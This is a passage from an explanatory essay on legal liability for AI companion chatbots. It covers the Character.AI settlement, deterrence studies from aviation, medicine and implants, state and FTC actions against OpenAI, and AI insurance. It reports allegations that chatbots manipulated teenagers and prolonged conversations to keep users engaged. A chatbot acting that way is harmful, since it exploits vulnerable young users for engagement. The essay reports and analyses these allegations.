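| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats, October 2025 | More families had sued in September | The FTC inquiry, California's new SB 243 and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors |
| OpenAI's age prediction, January 2026 | Seven more suits had followed in November | SB 243 had just taken effect, and OpenAI was planning an adult version |
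| Withdrawal of GPT-4o, February 2026 | The San Francisco cases were pending | Few users still chose it |

A company that faced the same reporters and regulators but no lawsuits would help researchers separate these influences. Meta comes close in one respect, since it was not a defendant in *Garcia* or *Raine*. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after Reuters reported that its internal guidelines had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. This suggests that publicity and regulators can prompt such changes without a suit over a death, though Meta had good reason to fear one.

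The lawsuits also helped create the other pressures. Garcia, A.F. and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, and much of the press coverage drew on their complaints. Counting only the effect of expected damages would therefore understate the lawsuits' influence. Publicity usually begins when a family files suit, before the company can raise a defense. But a defense that nearly always succeeded would eventually reduce publicity too, because lawyers who are paid only if they win would take fewer cases.

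### The January 2026 settlement

On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that Character Technologies, its founders and Google had agreed in principle to settle *Garcia* and four other cases, in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose how much the families would receive, how the defendants would divide the cost, or whether any defendant had promised to change a product. The defendants did not admit liability in the filings.

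Google's share would be particularly informative because Google did not operate the app but had allegedly helped to launch it. If Google paid most of the money, other large companies would have a reason to check the safety of the startups they support.

By settling, the families avoided a trial, years of appeals and the risk of losing, but they also left the main defenses undecided. Judge Conway never ruled on whether the chatbot's output was speech after reviewing the evidence. No jury considered whether the chatbot caused Sewell Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's decision to treat the app as a product.

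Companies that face many similar suits have reason to settle the ones likely to set bad precedents and fight the ones they expect to win. Marc Galanter described this strategy among frequent litigants in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). A grieving family usually has only one case and cares much more about its result than about the precedent it sets. Over time, this can make published law more favorable to companies, even if they pay a good deal in private settlements.

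A settlement can deter carelessness as well as a verdict can, since the company pays either way. However, an untested defense lowers the settlement amount. If both sides think the company has an even chance of winning on the First Amendment, a family with a $5 million loss may accept about $2.5 million. Other developers can't see that amount, so they can't tell how much ignoring a similar danger would cost them.

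Settling with the families also did not protect Character Technologies from state lawsuits. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company the day after the settlement became public.

### Small aircraft, hospitals and implants

In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok examined what happened when planes passed that age. The probability of an accident fell by about 14%, although it should have risen if liability had been preventing accidents. Owners and pilots, who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, seem to have become more careful. For example, they flew less at night and filed more flight plans.

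The study supports Shavell's point that victims take more care when they bear the loss. That could apply to a lawyer who relies on a chatbot for research and can check its citations, but it applies poorly to a suicidal teenager. The study also provides little evidence about how liability affects design, because the manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier. A chatbot company, by contrast, can change its model at any time.

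Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found the opposite pattern in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). They studied five states that adopted limits between 2003 and 2005 on malpractice damages for pain and other noneconomic losses. Using hospital records, they tracked preventable harms, such as certain infections and surgical complications, and compared the trends with those in states that did not adopt new limits. After the limits took effect, preventable harm gradually increased in the five states relative to the others.

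That result bears more directly on a defense that reduces what a company pays no matter how careful it was. A similar limit would greatly reduce damages for a teenager's death, because most of the loss is noneconomic when the victim has no earnings to replace, as is usual at that age. But the evidence from medicine is mixed. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), found no decline in quality after states limited damages, but they found signs of improvement where the law began holding doctors to a higher standard of care. If chatbot companies respond similarly, the standard of care that courts set may affect safety more than the size of awards does.

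Liability can also drive useful products off the market. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines one such case. Around 1990, jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon were breaking down inside patients. The implants' maker went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents from the material in each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant patents fell by roughly a third. Congress gave the suppliers special protection in 1998.

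A company that sells access to a general-purpose model is in a similar position when a small startup builds a companion app on the model. The company earns little from the startup but may be the only defendant able to pay damages, so it might cut off every such customer, including careful ones. But a model's developer largely determines how the model responds to a user in distress, whereas DuPont had little influence over how the implant worked. A fall in patents also doesn't necessarily hurt patients, since some of the abandoned implants might have injured people.

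Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability adds little to safety where customers and regulators already demand it. They estimated that getting $1 to a victim costs about another $1 in legal and administrative expenses. Chatbot suits could easily cost that much, given the many experts and records involved. But their argument also depends on customers avoiding dangerous products, and some customers demanded the return of GPT-4o, a model that families were about to blame for deaths. The warmth those customers missed was close to the trait that the plaintiffs call manipulative. Chatbots are also regulated much less than aircraft, where the government must approve a new design before anyone can sell it.

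Researchers will struggle to run a study like Zabinski and Black's on chatbots. If Illinois gave developers immunity and neighboring states did not, a company would probably still offer the same model in all of them, so users in Illinois might be no less safe than users elsewhere. Also, nobody tracks harm from chatbots the way hospitals routinely record infections and surgical complications.

### Governments as plaintiffs

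Even if every private suit failed, companies would still face suits from governments. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints.

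The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when it knew of serious dangers. Their examples include the age rating it claimed for its app and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These included ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August. OpenAI is thus using safety changes it made after the first suits as part of its defense in later ones.

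The states are following an approach that has already led Meta to settle over children's safety for $18 billion, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. In March, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in a suit by the state's attorney general, more than 60 times the award to K.G.M. the same month. More states may sue OpenAI. New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company in June on behalf of 42 states, seeking records on how it keeps users engaged and treats minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

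Several of OpenAI's defenses are weaker against claims of this kind:

- **Terms of use.** A state never agreed to arbitration or a $100 cap. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT collects data from people without accounts before they have seen any terms.
- **Product or service.** Florida's consumer protection law covers any "good or service," so it doesn't matter which ChatGPT is.
- **Causation and the user's fault.** Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The state can seek penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.
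- **Section 230 and the First Amendment.** Both apply to state civil suits, but OpenAI wrote its own safety claims, and the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

Florida also brings ordinary claims for negligence and strict liability, and OpenAI can answer those much as it would in a lawsuit brought by a family. Against the deception claims, it can argue that some of its statements are too vague or exaggerated to mislead anyone. That argument may apply to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket," which the Florida Attorney General quotes, but it would not apply to a statement that a particular safety test took place.

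Florida can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. OpenAI therefore can't escape a penalty just by avoiding research into the danger. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court found 20,000 such children and treated each as a separate violation of the rules on children's data, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. If it counted each misleading advertisement instead, the total might be far lower.

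However, suits over deception may encourage companies to change their statements more than their products. OpenAI could reduce its exposure by deleting promises about safety and adding warnings, without improving the model. Florida's claims about unfair practices and unsafe design address this gap, but OpenAI's other defenses apply best to those claims.

An injunction, a court order to stop or change some conduct, could affect the product directly. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 28, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT. The state also wants to limit ChatGPT's use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. It cites Altman's own calls for a slowdown in support of its request. No ruling on the motion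 appears to be public as of early December.

The First Amendment may help OpenAI more here than it would against a claim for damages. A ban on writing "I" would regulate the wording of every reply in advance, and a ban on all use by minors would block homework help as well as dangerous advice. The state would have a better chance of defending an order limited to age checks or crisis handling.

Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation over the Florida State University shooting. Their theory is that a person who had given ChatGPT's answers would face charges for helping the gunman. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* notes that no American court has applied such a theory to software. Prosecutors would normally have to prove that someone intended to assist the crime, which looks difficult if nobody at OpenAI read the conversations.

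In September 2025, the FTC began studying how seven companies' chatbots affect children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency often can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court limited its power to recover consumers' money. But its investigations often end in orders that last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. A company under such an order would have a strong reason to keep the safeguards it had promised, even if no family could sue over their absence.

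Public enforcement depends on the priorities of officials, who may settle or lose interest after an election. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general. A penalty paid to a state also does not necessarily compensate a family.

### What insurers will cover

A company that insures itself against lawsuits passes part of their cost to the insurer, so the effect of liability depends on what the policy covers and how the insurer prices it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for much of the industry, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. Many of these exclusions apply to ordinary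 business policies, so they affect a clinic or shop that uses a chatbot as well as the company that built it.

Insurers have little experience from which to predict losses from AI, and one flaw in a popular model could injure people across the country at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of coverage for AI risks, though some of its sources thought the amount was lower. Even $300 million would be small compared with the claims the company could face.

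Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive for safety. Suppose the hypothetical company buys a policy that covers all its claims, which would total $100 million a year without its $10 million safeguard and $40 million with it. An insurer that checks for the safeguard and prices accurately will charge about $60 million less if the company adopts it. An insurer that charges the same either way removes the company's reason to adopt it. Making the company pay 20% of each claim would restore that reason, because the safeguard would then save it $12 million in claims.

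An insurer could charge a chatbot company less if it tested long conversations, checked ages or let outside experts measure how its model responds to distress. In the 1980s, some malpractice insurers similarly offered discounts to anesthesiologists who continuously monitored patients' oxygen levels. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, already combines coverage for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. But Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the motivation to make their customers safer. They may find it easier to raise prices or exclude a risk than to learn how to reduce it.

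A legal defense can also reduce these discounts. If the hypothetical company could defeat 90% of its claims regardless of its precautions, the safeguard would save an insurer only $6 million a year. Even a discount that passed on the whole saving would not cover the safeguard's cost.

Insurance exclusions affect large and small companies differently. OpenAI can pay many claims itself, so losing coverage gives it more reason to prevent injuries. Losing coverage gives little added reason to a startup that couldn't pay a large verdict anyway. Lawmakers could require such companies to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. A startup would then have to persuade an insurer that its product was reasonably safe before selling it, and would pay higher premiums for a riskier product. For now, insurers would struggle to set those premiums, partly because the amounts paid in settlements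 like Character.AI's are secret.
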